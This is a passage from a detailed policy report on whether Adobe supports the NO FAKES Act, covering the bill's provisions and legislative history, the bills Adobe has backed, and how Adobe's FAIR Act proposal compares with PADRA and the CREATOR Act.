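# Adobe's position on the NO FAKES Act and other federal deepfake bills

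## What would the NO FAKES Act do, and where does it stand?

The NO FAKES Act is a bill in the US Congress that would give every person a federal right to control realistic computer-made imitations of their voice and appearance. The name stands for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe. Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, lead it in the Senate as S. 4591. Representatives María Salazar and Madeleine Dean sponsor the companion House bill, H.R. 8915. Record labels, film studios, performers' unions and technology companies including OpenAI, IBM and YouTube have endorsed it. Secondhand accounts often list Adobe, the software company that makes Photoshop and the Firefly image generator, as a supporter, but it is not on the sponsors' own list of May 2026.

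### What existing law covers

A digital replica is a realistic computer-made imitation of a real person's voice or appearance. The sponsors' best-known example is "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-generated voices of the pop stars Drake and The Weeknd (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). It drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming platforms took it down.

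Copyright does little to help a singer whose voice is imitated. It protects original works fixed in a lasting form, such as a recording or a photograph. Nobody authored a voice or a face, and a style is closer to an idea, which anyone may use. The owner of a sound recording can stop people from copying the recorded sounds, but the statute explicitly allows new recordings that imitate them, however closely. A cloned voice singing a new melody with new words may therefore infringe no copyright. Whether a company may copy recordings to train the cloning software is a separate dispute.

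State law fills part of the gap through the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness (recognizable appearance, such as the face). In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a Ford commercial in which a hired vocalist imitated her, and held that California law protects a widely known, distinctive voice. Other states protect less or protect different things, and they disagree on whether the right survives death. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the result a patchwork.

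The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, also allows claims for false endorsement, a false suggestion that someone sponsors or approves a product. Tom Waits sued the snack maker Frito-Lay under the Act and California law after its radio advertisement imitated his voice, and an appeals court upheld most of his award in 1992. But the claim depends on confusion about an endorsement, and many harmful fakes don't involve one. Blackburn's office also cites a Baltimore high school athletic director who was arrested after using AI to fake a recording of the school's principal making racist remarks. The recording didn't advertise a product, so neither the Lanham Act nor a right limited to commercial use covers it well.

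### Who would hold the new right, and for how long

The current text is the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported on June 24, 2026 (U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026). It defines a digital replica more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a new, computer-generated, highly realistic imitation that is readily identifiable as a particular individual. An altered recording of a real performance also counts if the alteration changes the performance's fundamental character. Remixing and remastering with the copyright holder's permission do not count. The definition also does not cover an artist's style, because a picture in a living illustrator's style reproduces neither that person's voice nor their face.

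Every individual, famous or not, would hold the right. It would be a property right, but a living person could not sell it outright and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. A living person could only license it, for at most ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's license would need court approval, last at most five years, and end when the minor turns 18. A union contract that addresses digital replicas could replace these terms. A replica made under a valid license could stay in use after the license expires, as long as the use still matches the license's terms.

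After death, the right passes to heirs for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. For each renewal, they must show authorized public use of the voice or likeness in the last two years of the expiring period and file a notice with the Copyright Office. The committee made the use requirement easier to meet by counting the commercial availability of a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable. A singer's estate would meet this requirement without licensing any new replicas if the singer's albums were still on sale. The right also extends to people who died before enactment, although estates of the long dead must register to claim it.

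### Who would be liable

The bill would impose liability for making an unauthorized replica available to the public, for instance by posting, broadcasting or distributing it, or for offering a product or service built to make unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people. Donaldson describes people who "produce or distribute" a replica as liable, but under the committee's text, someone who clones a voice and never releases the result commits no violation.

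A product falls under the second category if it is designed primarily to make such replicas, has only limited commercial use apart from that, or is promoted by its seller for that purpose. A separate safe harbor (a conditional protection from liability) covers the makers of all other tools when their customers publish replicas. It would ordinarily protect the maker of a general-purpose image editor or voice generator, which matters to a company with Adobe's product line. It would not protect the maker of an app marketed as a way to sing in a particular star's voice without permission.

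Liability also depends on knowledge. An ordinary person or company can be liable only if it actually knows that the replica is unauthorized or willfully avoids knowing, and it escapes liability by removing the material as soon as feasible after learning the truth. A platform that hosts other people's uploads can be liable only if it receives a formal complaint or a court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one. Platforms could not rely on Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from most claims over what users post, because the bill counts as an intellectual property law for the purposes of that statute.

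Several uses are exempt:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage, where the replica is the subject of the coverage or materially relevant to it;
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, including somewhat fictionalized ones, unless the replica creates a false impression that the person really took part;
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- fleeting or negligible uses, and advertisements for any of these exempt works.

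None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas. Qualifying nonprofit libraries and archives have their own exclusion, as do accredited nonprofit schools and universities acting without a commercial purpose.

The committee added a provision that shields a publisher from liability if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person either lacks public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. A famous person can therefore still sue over a coincidental resemblance. A notice that AI made the recording, or that the person imitated did not approve it, is not a defense.

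### One cloned song, from upload to lawsuit

Suppose a hobbyist generates a song in the cloned voice of a living singer and posts it on a video-sharing site, knowing that the singer never agreed. Unless an exemption applies, the hobbyist would be liable as soon as the song is posted, but the site would not be liable because it has received no complaint.

The singer, or a record label with an exclusive contract, then sends a signed written notice to the agent the site has registered with the Copyright Office. The notice identifies the singer, gives the song's location, and states a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized and that no exemption applies. To keep its safe harbor, the site must remove the song as soon as technologically and practically feasible and take reasonable steps to tell both sides about the removal. It must also remove later uploads that match the song's digital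 fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. Beyond that, the site has no duty to search for replicas.

If the hobbyist believes the song is a parody, they can contest the removal with a counter-notice. It must include a physical signature witnessed by a notary, contact details including an address, and an explanation, under penalty of perjury, of why the song is lawful. The hobbyist must also accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law whose takedown procedure served as the model, accepts an electronic signature and doesn't require a notary.

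After a counter-notice, the bill lets the site choose whether to restore the song. If the site "opts to replace" it, the site must send the complainant a copy of the counter-notice and wait at least 14 days. If the singer sues, the song comes down or stays down. Donaldson writes that the content "is restored" if nobody sues within 14 days, but the bill doesn't require this, and a site that never restores the song faces no penalty under it. The copyright procedure gives sites a stronger reason to restore material, because a site that ignores a valid counter-notice can lose its protection against claims by the user whose material it removed.

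Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for $25,000, or for the injured party's actual damages plus legal fees if that is more. Failing to consider the issues in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation.

If the hobbyist posted anonymously, the singer can ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering the site to disclose what it knows about the poster's identity. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order, without a judge first considering whether the song is a parody. The singer has three years after discovering the violation to sue. A winning plaintiff receives either the fixed sum below or actual damages plus the defendant's profits from the violation, whichever is greater.

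| Defendant | Unauthorized replica | Product built to make replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

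For the hobbyist, the fixed sum would be $5,000. A site that made no effort to comply would reach the $750,000 ceiling after 150 transmissions of the song, which a popular upload passes in minutes. A site with a registered agent would pay only actual damages if it reasonably but wrongly believed that the song was not a digital replica. Courts could also order removal and add punitive damages for willful violations. A winning plaintiff would recover legal fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the suit was in bad faith.

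The singer might also have a claim under state law, because the bill would override it only in part. The bill would preempt state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, but it would leave in place any state replica law that existed on January 2, 2025, and any state statute on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whenever enacted. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects name, image, likeness and voice, would remain in effect, as Donaldson notes. A nationwide platform would be protected from many future state laws but would still have to comply with the older ones.

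### Four versions and a Senate objection

The senators published a discussion draft in October 2023. It had no takedown procedure, and the right lasted 70 years after death. The July 2024 bill added notice and takedown and replaced the 70-year term with ten years that could be renewed. In April 2025 the sponsors added the provisions on replica-making products and on matching re-uploads by digital fingerprint.

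The version of May 20, 2026 added a counter-notice, after open-internet groups objected that users had no formal way to contest a removal. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Manatt, treats the counter-notice as the most significant change. The May version also added the exclusions for libraries, archives and educational institutions, and made technical changes for music streaming services. In June the committee added the rule on coincidental resemblance and the protection against creditors, and removed material that players generate inside video games from the definition of user uploads.

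The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026, though some members had reservations. According to *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, an account of the session by the consultancy Cogent Strategies, Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and Democrat Alex Padilla remarked on the duties the bill places on platforms. Donaldson reports that some senators agreed to keep working with the sponsors on protections for legitimate speech before the bill reached the floor. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill when she wrote, four days after the vote.

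On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, "at least as of now," and offered to work with her. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, says he thought the bill wasn't ready on free speech grounds and asked whether it might cover satire or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Coons replied that hearings, technical review and a committee vote had made this "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

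The dispute went beyond the bill's wording. Cruz and Blackburn had disagreed since 2025 over whether Congress should block states from regulating AI. Raw Story reports that negotiators failed over the summer of 2026 to include the NO FAKES Act in a larger package on that question and children's online safety, and that Cruz told Trump the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

By October 8 the bill had stalled in the Senate, as Coats reported in *First Amendment Concerns Delay Radio's AI Deepfake Shield* (2026). An objection blocks passage by unanimous consent, but Senate leaders can still schedule a debate and a vote. That takes floor time and, if opponents hold out, 60 votes to end debate. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the bill lapses then unless it has passed both chambers.

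## Which federal deepfake bills has Adobe supported?

Adobe has publicly backed five federal bills on deepfakes, AI labeling or AI imitation since 2021. It has apparently never taken a public position on the NO FAKES Act. The belief that Adobe supports that bill seems to come from an April 2025 press release that named the company by mistake.

### The mistaken NO FAKES listing

The sponsors introduced the first full version of the bill in July 2024. The accompanying release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Klobuchar, Tillis Introduce Bill to Protect Individuals' Voices and Likenesses* (2024), listed 15 endorsers, mostly from film and music. The list included OpenAI and IBM but not Adobe.

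On April 9, 2025, the day the sponsors reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, put out a release about the bill's backers. The legal news site IPWatchdog took its list of supporters from the release and included Adobe in its article *NO FAKES Act Reintroduced to Support from Both Big Tech and Creators*. Two days later, IPWatchdog deleted the name and added a note: "The RIAA release named Adobe in error." It did not explain how the error happened.

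The RIAA's release (2025) has also changed. It now names only OpenAI, Google and IBM as technology industry supporters, and it has no correction notice. IPWatchdog's quotation from the same sentence still includes Amazon, so the RIAA has apparently removed Amazon's name too.

At least one widely read outlet, Music Business Worldwide, had not corrected its story as of March 2026. *NO FAKES Act aimed at cracking down on deepfakes reintroduced* still listed Adobe among the technology companies supporting the bill.

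When the sponsors introduced a revised version on May 20, 2026, their list of supporters had grown to more than 35 names. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn added TikTok, YouTube and the stock-photo company Getty Images, among others, but again not Adobe. Sponsors would want to advertise the support of such a well-known company, so Adobe's absence from both lists is good evidence that it had not endorsed the bill.

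Companies that lobby Congress must report each quarter on the specific issues they raised, and four of Adobe's reports do not mention the NO FAKES Act. Adobe recorded support for the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act, a different bill on voice and likeness, in its *Lobbying Report* (2025) of April 21, 2025, its *Lobbying Report* (2025) of July 18, 2025, and its *Lobbying Report* (2026) of January 19, 2026. The July 2025 report covers the quarter of the mistaken listing. The fourth, its *Lobbying Report* (2026) of July 20, 2026, covers the quarter in which the sponsors introduced the revised NO FAKES Act and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it.

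The NO FAKES Act's absence from both 2025 filings is limited evidence of Adobe's position. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is also missing from them, although Adobe publicly backed it that spring, and entries as broad as "Intellectual property" could cover conversations about almost any bill in the field. Adobe does use these reports to record opposition, though. In April and July 2025 it listed its opposition to the RESTORE Patent Rights Act alongside its support for the digital replicas bill, but it recorded no opposition to the NO FAKES Act.

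Adobe's closest public remark on the NO FAKES Act came thirteen days after the sponsors introduced the 2026 version. In *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026), a blog post about another bill, Adobe wrote that "some new legislative proposals address voice and likeness" and complained that they leave the style of illustrators and other visual artists unprotected. It did not name the proposals or otherwise criticize them. Adobe has given no public reason for not endorsing the NO FAKES Act.

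### The bills Adobe has backed

The five bills cover quite different subjects, and Adobe's commitment to them ranges from signing a coalition letter to lobbying for more than a year.

| Bill | What Adobe did | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Task Force Act | Published a statement of support | August 2021 | Reached the Senate calendar; lapsed January 2023 |
| Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act | Welcomed it, then lobbied for it | From December 2024 | First version lapsed January 2025 |
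| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Signed a coalition letter | April 2025 | Law since May 2025 |
| Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act | Endorsed it | April 2026 | Introduced in the House |
| CREATOR Act | Endorsed it and lobbied for it | June 2026 | Referred to the House Judiciary Committee |

The **Deepfake Task Force Act**, proposed by Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman, would have created a temporary task force, chaired by the Department of Homeland Security, with members from government, universities, civil society and industry. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Create Task Force at DHS*, the task force would have explored how a standard for "digital content provenance" could slow the spread of deepfakes. Provenance here means a record of where a file came from and how people have changed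 it.

Adobe was already building such a system. Its Content Credentials are metadata attached to a file that record who made it, how, and whether AI was used. In August 2021, Adobe executive Dana Rao set out the company's commitment to the bill in *Deepfake Task Force*. In July 2022, Rao promoted Content Credentials at a policy event in Washington, and Broadband Breakfast's *Deepfakes Pose National Security Threat, Private Sector Tackles Issue* (2022) reported that Adobe still supported the bill.

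The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May 2022, according to ProPublica's record, but the Senate took no further action and the bill lapsed with that Congress. In an April 2025 report, Adobe nevertheless listed itself as in favor of "S 2559," the bill's old number. This was probably left over from earlier filings, since the report also covers spending bills for fiscal year 2024. The number was gone by July.

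**Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA).** Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, introduced this bill in December 2024 to protect voices and likenesses from some commercial misuse. Adobe first responded in *An artist's style is precious* (2024), posted on December 20. The company did not endorse the bill but said it was "encouraged by the momentum around" bills like Issa's.

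Adobe later used firmer language. All four lobbying reports use the word "support," and in *Striking the right bargain for creativity and innovation*, an undated article it paid to place on Axios, Adobe wrote that it "supports legislation like" PADRA. So Adobe favors some federal protection for voice and likeness, though it has not endorsed the NO FAKES Act. In the same article, it asked for a broader right that would also cover an artist's style.

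Issa introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, too late for it to advance. Adobe was still reporting support for it in July 2026.

The **TAKE IT DOWN Act** makes it a crime to publish intimate images, whether authentic or AI-generated, without the consent of the person shown, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice. On April 10, after the Senate had passed the bill, MLex's *X and Adobe join effort to pass Take It Down Act* (2025) reported that both companies had joined a letter urging House leaders to pass it too. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children led the letter, which was backed by about 185 organizations representing victims, their families and law enforcement.

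Adobe is also one of the 124 organizations on the Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok are on the list too, and by then support was close to an industry consensus. President Trump signed the bill in May 2025, making it the only one of the five to become law.

The MLex report appeared one day after the RIAA's release and one day before IPWatchdog's correction, so Adobe was linked to two deepfake bills in the same week, one of them incorrectly. Support for one bill is weak evidence of support for the other. Representative María Salazar led both bills in the House, but Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, later blocked the NO FAKES Act.

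Representatives Valerie Foushee, Don Beyer and James Moylan introduced the **Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act** on April 24, 2026. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidelines for marking AI-generated images, video and audio with watermarks, digital fingerprints and metadata. NIST would also help platforms identify such material and work on standards for labeling AI-written text.

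*Foushee, Beyer, and Moylan Introduce the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026), a release from Representative Valerie Foushee's office, names Adobe as one of the bill's endorsers. In it, Jace Johnson, Adobe's vice president of global public policy, praises the bill for recognizing a "shared responsibility of generative AI developers and digital platforms." The platforms' role matters to Adobe because a label is of little use if a social network removes it when someone uploads the file.

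The bill had an earlier version in the previous Congress. Two other endorsers, a licensing group for visual artists and the Society of Composers & Lyricists, said they were supporting the bill "again." Johnson made no such claim for Adobe, and there is no sign that the company endorsed the 2024 version. Adobe listed the new bill in its July 2026 lobbying report without stating a position, though it had publicly endorsed the bill three months earlier.

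Adobe announced its support for the **CREATOR Act** on June 2, 2026, the day Representatives Beth Van Duyne, Yvette Clarke and Foushee introduced it. The bill would protect visual artists against AI imitation of their styles. In its July lobbying report, Adobe listed support for the bill under copyright and computer industry issues. Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks legislation, shows that the bill was referred to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced and lists no later action.

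### Bills without a known endorsement

Several other deepfake and labeling bills overlap with Adobe's stated interests, but there is no document showing that the company endorsed them.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban deliberately misleading AI-generated audio and images of federal candidates in political advertising, with exceptions for parody, satire and news. Fifteen companies, including IBM, Salesforce and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, signed Business for America's *Letter to Congress on Election AI Legislation* (2024) in support of the bill. Adobe did not sign, but neither did most technology companies, so its absence doesn't amount to opposition.

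The COPIED Act is closer to what Adobe has asked for. It would direct NIST to develop standards for provenance and watermarks and bar anyone, including search engines and social media companies, from removing or tampering with provenance information. It would also prohibit using material that carries this information to train AI models without permission. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes* describes these terms for the 2025 version.

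That release does not list Adobe among its "major endorsements", and *Organizations in Support of Cantwell-led COPIED Act*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, does not list it among supporters of the 2024 version. Both lists consist of performers' unions, music groups, news publishers and advocacy organizations, with no major technology company on either, so Adobe's absence is less informative than its absence from the NO FAKES lists, which include IBM and OpenAI.

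The same goes for the AI Labeling Act of 2026, which would require clear labels on AI-generated content. *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, from Senator Curtis's office, lists 15 endorsers. All are unions, creators' associations or consumer groups, and Adobe is not among them.

Adobe disclosed in July 2026 that it had lobbied on the REAL Act, but it has not said whether it supports or opposes the bill. The bill would require federal agencies to label AI-generated images and videos they publish, along with any AI-generated text that no human has reviewed, according to *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content* (2025), from Representative Bill Foster's office. None of the four lobbying reports lists the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people responsible, and Adobe does not appear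 to have endorsed it elsewhere.

### How often Adobe asks for Content Credentials

Adobe has backed five bills, and its case for four of them involved Content Credentials or provenance more generally. Provenance was the subject of the Deepfake Task Force Act and is central to the Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act. PADRA and the CREATOR Act deal with imitation, but Adobe promoted Content Credentials in its arguments for both. In the Axios article, Johnson argued that artists need a way to identify themselves and get credit before a law against imitation can help them. The fifth bill is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, for which Adobe joined a campaign about removing images.

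Adobe made its fullest case to Congress in November 2023, at a Senate forum on AI and elections. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Andy Parsons (2023) wrote on behalf of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led coalition that promotes Content Credentials. He argued against relying on deepfake detection software because it makes too many mistakes and often catches a fake only after millions of people have seen it.

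Parsons also thought voters would learn little from a bare "AI" label. His example was a candidate who uses AI to remove a distracting background from a photograph of herself shaking hands with voters. The picture contains AI edits, but the handshake really happened. Content Credentials would let a viewer see what had changed and decide whether it mattered.

Creators can choose not to use the system, and platforms can strip the data out. Parsons therefore asked Congress to consider requiring political campaigns to attach Content Credentials or similar records to their online material, and to require that the records stay with a file wherever it goes. He asked the House and Senate to do the same for their own digital content. Adobe had already asked the Federal Election Commission to require provenance data in federal campaign materials.

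Adobe has an interest in the outcome because it builds Content Credentials into its own products. But the underlying standard is open and the code is free, so other companies could comply with such a requirement without buying anything from Adobe.

Adobe made a similar request in 2024 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, about a proposed agency rule rather than a bill. According to EPIC (2024), a privacy advocacy group, the rule would require broadcasters to ask political advertisers whether they had used AI-generated content, announce on air when an advertisement contained it, and keep records of the disclosure. EPIC wanted more detailed announcements, because a general one would not distinguish an AI-written jingle from a deepfake of an opponent.

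Adobe supported the FCC's proposed AI ad disclosure rule and asked the agency to build Content Credentials into it, according to Radio Ink's *Adobe Advocates For FCC AI Ad Disclosure Rule, With A Catch*. The company made its case in a written filing and in meetings with the staff of Commissioners Geoffrey Starks and Anna Gomez. Broadcasters objected that the disclosures would overburden radio and television stations. Adobe still listed the proposal among its lobbying issues in July 2026.

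## How does Adobe's FAIR Act proposal differ from these bills?

Adobe's Federal Anti-Impersonation Right (FAIR) Act would let artists sue people who deliberately use AI to imitate their style for commercial gain. The NO FAKES Act would protect voice and appearance instead, and would also apply to noncommercial uses. Adobe proposed the FAIR Act in Senate testimony and a blog post in 2023, but no member of Congress introduced it as a bill. Adobe later backed two bills that partly overlap with it. The Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA) works through trademark law, and the CREATOR Act would create a new right in visual style.

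### What Adobe proposed in 2023

Axios (2023) reported Adobe's FAIR Act proposal on July 12, the day Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, presented it to the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee. Adobe's customers had asked what happens when someone uses AI to copy an artist's style and then competes with the artist. In *Written Testimony of Dana Rao*, Rao (2023) proposed letting artists sue anyone "intentionally and commercially impersonating their work through AI tools." Artists could claim statutory damages, which are set by law, so they would not have to prove how many sales they had lost to the imitation.

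Adobe expanded on the idea in a September 12 blog post, *The FAIR Act* (2023). The Fashion Law, a legal news site, quotes two examples from the post. Under the proposal, an artist could still explore someone's style, build on it "in a unique way" and sell the result under their own name, but someone could not type an artist's name into a prompt and pass off the output for financial benefit.

Adobe was less consistent about likeness. In his written testimony, Rao focused on style and suggested that Congress could create a separate federal right of publicity for likenesses. In his spoken remarks, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), he proposed a single right against imitation of an artist's "style or likeness." He apparently had voices in mind too, since he cited the AI-made song in Frank Sinatra's voice that had opened the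 hearing as an example of the problem.

After the hearing, Senator Thom Tillis asked who should be liable when AI output infringes a copyright. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, Rao extended his answer to impersonation and put responsibility on "the person misusing the AI tool." He wrote that whether the toolmaker is also accountable should typically depend on its contract with the user. Such a contract can settle which of them pays a judgment, but it would not give the artist a claim against the toolmaker, because the artist is not a party to it.

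Rao's testimony and answers left most of the drafting problems open. Rao did not define a style, suggest an amount for damages, or say how close an imitation must come, how long the right would last, what platforms should do about complaints, or which uses, such as parody, would be exempt. It is also unclear whether an artist would have to show that buyers were deceived. The phrase "passed off" in the September post suggests so, but Rao's testimony was mainly about economic competition, which can hurt an artist even if every buyer knows who made the picture.

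### PADRA's presumption of confusion

Under the Lanham Act, a celebrity who sues over a false endorsement must prove that the public is likely to be confused, often with expensive surveys. The *Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), which Representative Darrell Issa introduced, would reverse that burden. If a seller used a digital replica in connection with goods or services, the court would presume confusion, and the seller would have to disprove it, perhaps with a customer survey or a prominent disclaimer.

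Issa first published a discussion draft. *Rep. Darrell Issa proposes Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA)*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, describes the same amendment to trademark law and the same presumption in that draft. The post favors this approach over the NO FAKES Act because a law confined to one kind of harm is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

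PADRA's definition of a digital replica covers more than "the voice, image, and likeness of individuals," which is how the Office of Rep. Darrell Issa (2024) summarized the bill's protection. It also includes a distinctive "characteristic of the creative works" of a living person, if people in the relevant market associate that characteristic only with that person. The copy must be identical to the characteristic or substantially indistinguishable from it, and the purpose of duplicating it must be apparent from the copy itself. An illustrator's highly recognizable way of drawing faces might qualify for protection, but a picture that merely recalls the illustrator's work would not count as a replica. PADRA is therefore closer to the FAIR Act than Adobe's description of it as a bill on likeness and voice suggests.

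A plaintiff who relies on the presumption gives up all other claims over the same use, including state right of publicity claims, except those for copyright, patent and registered trademark infringement and for trademark dilution. On August 3, 2026, Issa introduced H.R. 10025, which has the same official title as the 2024 bill, according to the Congressional Record. The House referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

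### The CREATOR Act's right in style

The CREATOR Act is the closest bill yet to Adobe's 2023 proposal. Adobe championed it, Axios reported when it was introduced in June 2026 (*Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*). The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends.

The introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026), would give visual artists control over "stylistic impersonation." To qualify, a picture must meet three conditions:

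- AI generated all or a material part of it.
- Someone used prompts, settings or marketing to make it emulate visual traits that the public associates with a particular artist.
- It combines those traits in a way likely to mislead a "reasonable viewer" about its source or approval, or likely "to affect the commercial market for the visual artist's work."

The last condition contains an "or," so an artist could win without showing that anyone was likely to be misled. Representative Beth Van Duyne, the lead sponsor, gave a different impression when she told Axios that the bill relies on an "ordinary observer test," meaning that an ordinary person could easily recognize the imitation. That phrase comes from copyright law and is not in the bill. The nearest equivalent in the bill is the "reasonable viewer," which applies only if the artist argues that the picture is misleading.

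The CREATOR Act would give individual human artists a right covering still images such as illustrations, photographs and paintings, but not films or sound recordings. The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn't Protect Creators From AI Theft* mentions the many AI pictures made in 2025 in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Under the act, a studio could not claim the right itself, but it could acquire an individual artist's right by written agreement. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, the CREATOR Act would let living people sell their right outright, so a publisher could make the transfer a condition of a commission.

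The right would last for the artist's life plus ten years, and heirs could renew it until 50 years after the artist's death. An artist who wins a case could choose either actual damages plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $10,000 to $150,000 per work, depending on how deliberate and commercial the violation was.

Adobe describes the bill as aimed at "deliberate commercial impersonation" and says it does not restrict fan work, but the text is less clear. It covers public distribution "whether for sale or otherwise" and has no exclusion for fan work, so a fan who posts a free picture might be liable if the picture was likely to affect the artist's market. A court could read the bill more narrowly, because its list of prohibited acts ends with "or otherwise commercially exploiting," which may imply that all of them must be commercial.

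### How the four compare

| | FAIR Act proposal | PADRA (2024 text) | CREATOR Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Artists' style; likeness in some versions | Living people's voice, likeness and other distinctive traits, including those of their creative works | Visual artists' style in still images | Anyone's voice and visual likeness |
| Intent or knowledge | Intentional imitation | Purpose of duplicating must be apparent; no proof of knowledge needed | Intentional imitation, plus knowing or avoiding knowing that the picture meets the definition | Knowing, or willfully avoiding knowing, that the replica is unauthorized |
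| Commercial use | Required | Must involve goods or services | Sale or public distribution | Not required |
| Toolmakers | Left to contracts with users | No special rule | Liable only if they both configure and promote a tool for imitating artists | Liable if they design or promote a tool mainly for replicas of specific people |
| Platforms | No rule proposed | No new safe harbor | Must remove material after a valid notice | Must also remove matching re-uploads |
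| Speech exceptions | None specified | News, commentary, parody, scholarship, education, mainly expressive works | News, commentary, parody of the artist or style, teaching, biography | News, commentary, parody, scholarship, documentaries |

The CREATOR Act's speech exceptions do not apply to someone who commercially exploits an imitation and intends to mislead people about its source or approval. PADRA also exempts anything else that the First Amendment protects, and the CREATOR Act has a similar general clause, but neither clause defines the limits of protected speech.

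### Three cases and a variation

The NO FAKES Act is designed for cases like a new song released in a cloned singer's voice. PADRA probably wouldn't help that singer, because it exempts works that are primarily expressive rather than commercial, though it could apply if a company used the cloned voice in a jingle. The FAIR Act might cover the song if it were released for profit, given Rao's Sinatra example, but not if a hobbyist shared it for free. The CREATOR Act excludes sound recordings.

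If a supplement company's advertisement shows an AI-generated replica of a famous actor praising its pills, the actor could sue under either the NO FAKES Act or PADRA. Under PADRA, the actor would not have to prove confusion, but the company might escape liability with a clear disclaimer, which is no defense under the NO FAKES Act. The FAIR Act would apply only if it covered likeness and counted actors as artists. The CREATOR Act would not apply, because the advertisement copies a face rather than a visual artist's style.

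Suppose a seller types a living illustrator's name into an image generator and sells the pictures as the illustrator's own work. The FAIR Act is mainly aimed at this case, and the CREATOR Act also covers it, but the NO FAKES Act doesn't cover style. The illustrator can already sue under the Lanham Act, which prohibits misleading buyers about who made a product. PADRA would make that suit easier if the pictures were nearly indistinguishable from the illustrator's work, and the CREATOR Act would add statutory damages.

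The bills differ most when only the style is copied and no one is deceived. If the seller labeled every picture "Made with AI, not by the artist," a Lanham Act claim would be weak, and the label could rebut PADRA's presumption. The outcome under the FAIR Act is uncertain because Adobe never settled whether a claim would require deception. The illustrator could still win under the CREATOR Act if the pictures were likely to affect the market for the originals.

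The CREATOR Act sets no minimum for that effect, so almost any cheap substitute that sells well might qualify. The illustrator would still have to prove that the seller knew the pictures met the legal definition, or deliberately avoided finding out. A human painter who imitated the same style without AI would not be liable.

The US Copyright Office had already advised against a right of this kind. Its July 2024 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1: Digital Replicas*, recommended a federal law on replicas of voice and appearance but did not recommend covering artistic style at that time. The office took artists' concerns seriously but noted that artists may already have remedies under copyright law when an output is too similar to a particular work, and under the Lanham Act when a seller misleads buyers. It also saw policy reasons not to give anyone property-like rights in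 a style itself.

The office's argument is strong for pictures sold under the illustrator's name, because existing law already covers that deception. But existing law does not help an illustrator whose imitator labels everything honestly. That illustrator may lose income, but preventing the loss would mean restricting a form of competition that copyright law has always allowed. Adobe responds that AI has changed the scale of imitation, because anyone can now imitate a style in seconds and flood the market with the results.

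### Does the plan suit Adobe?

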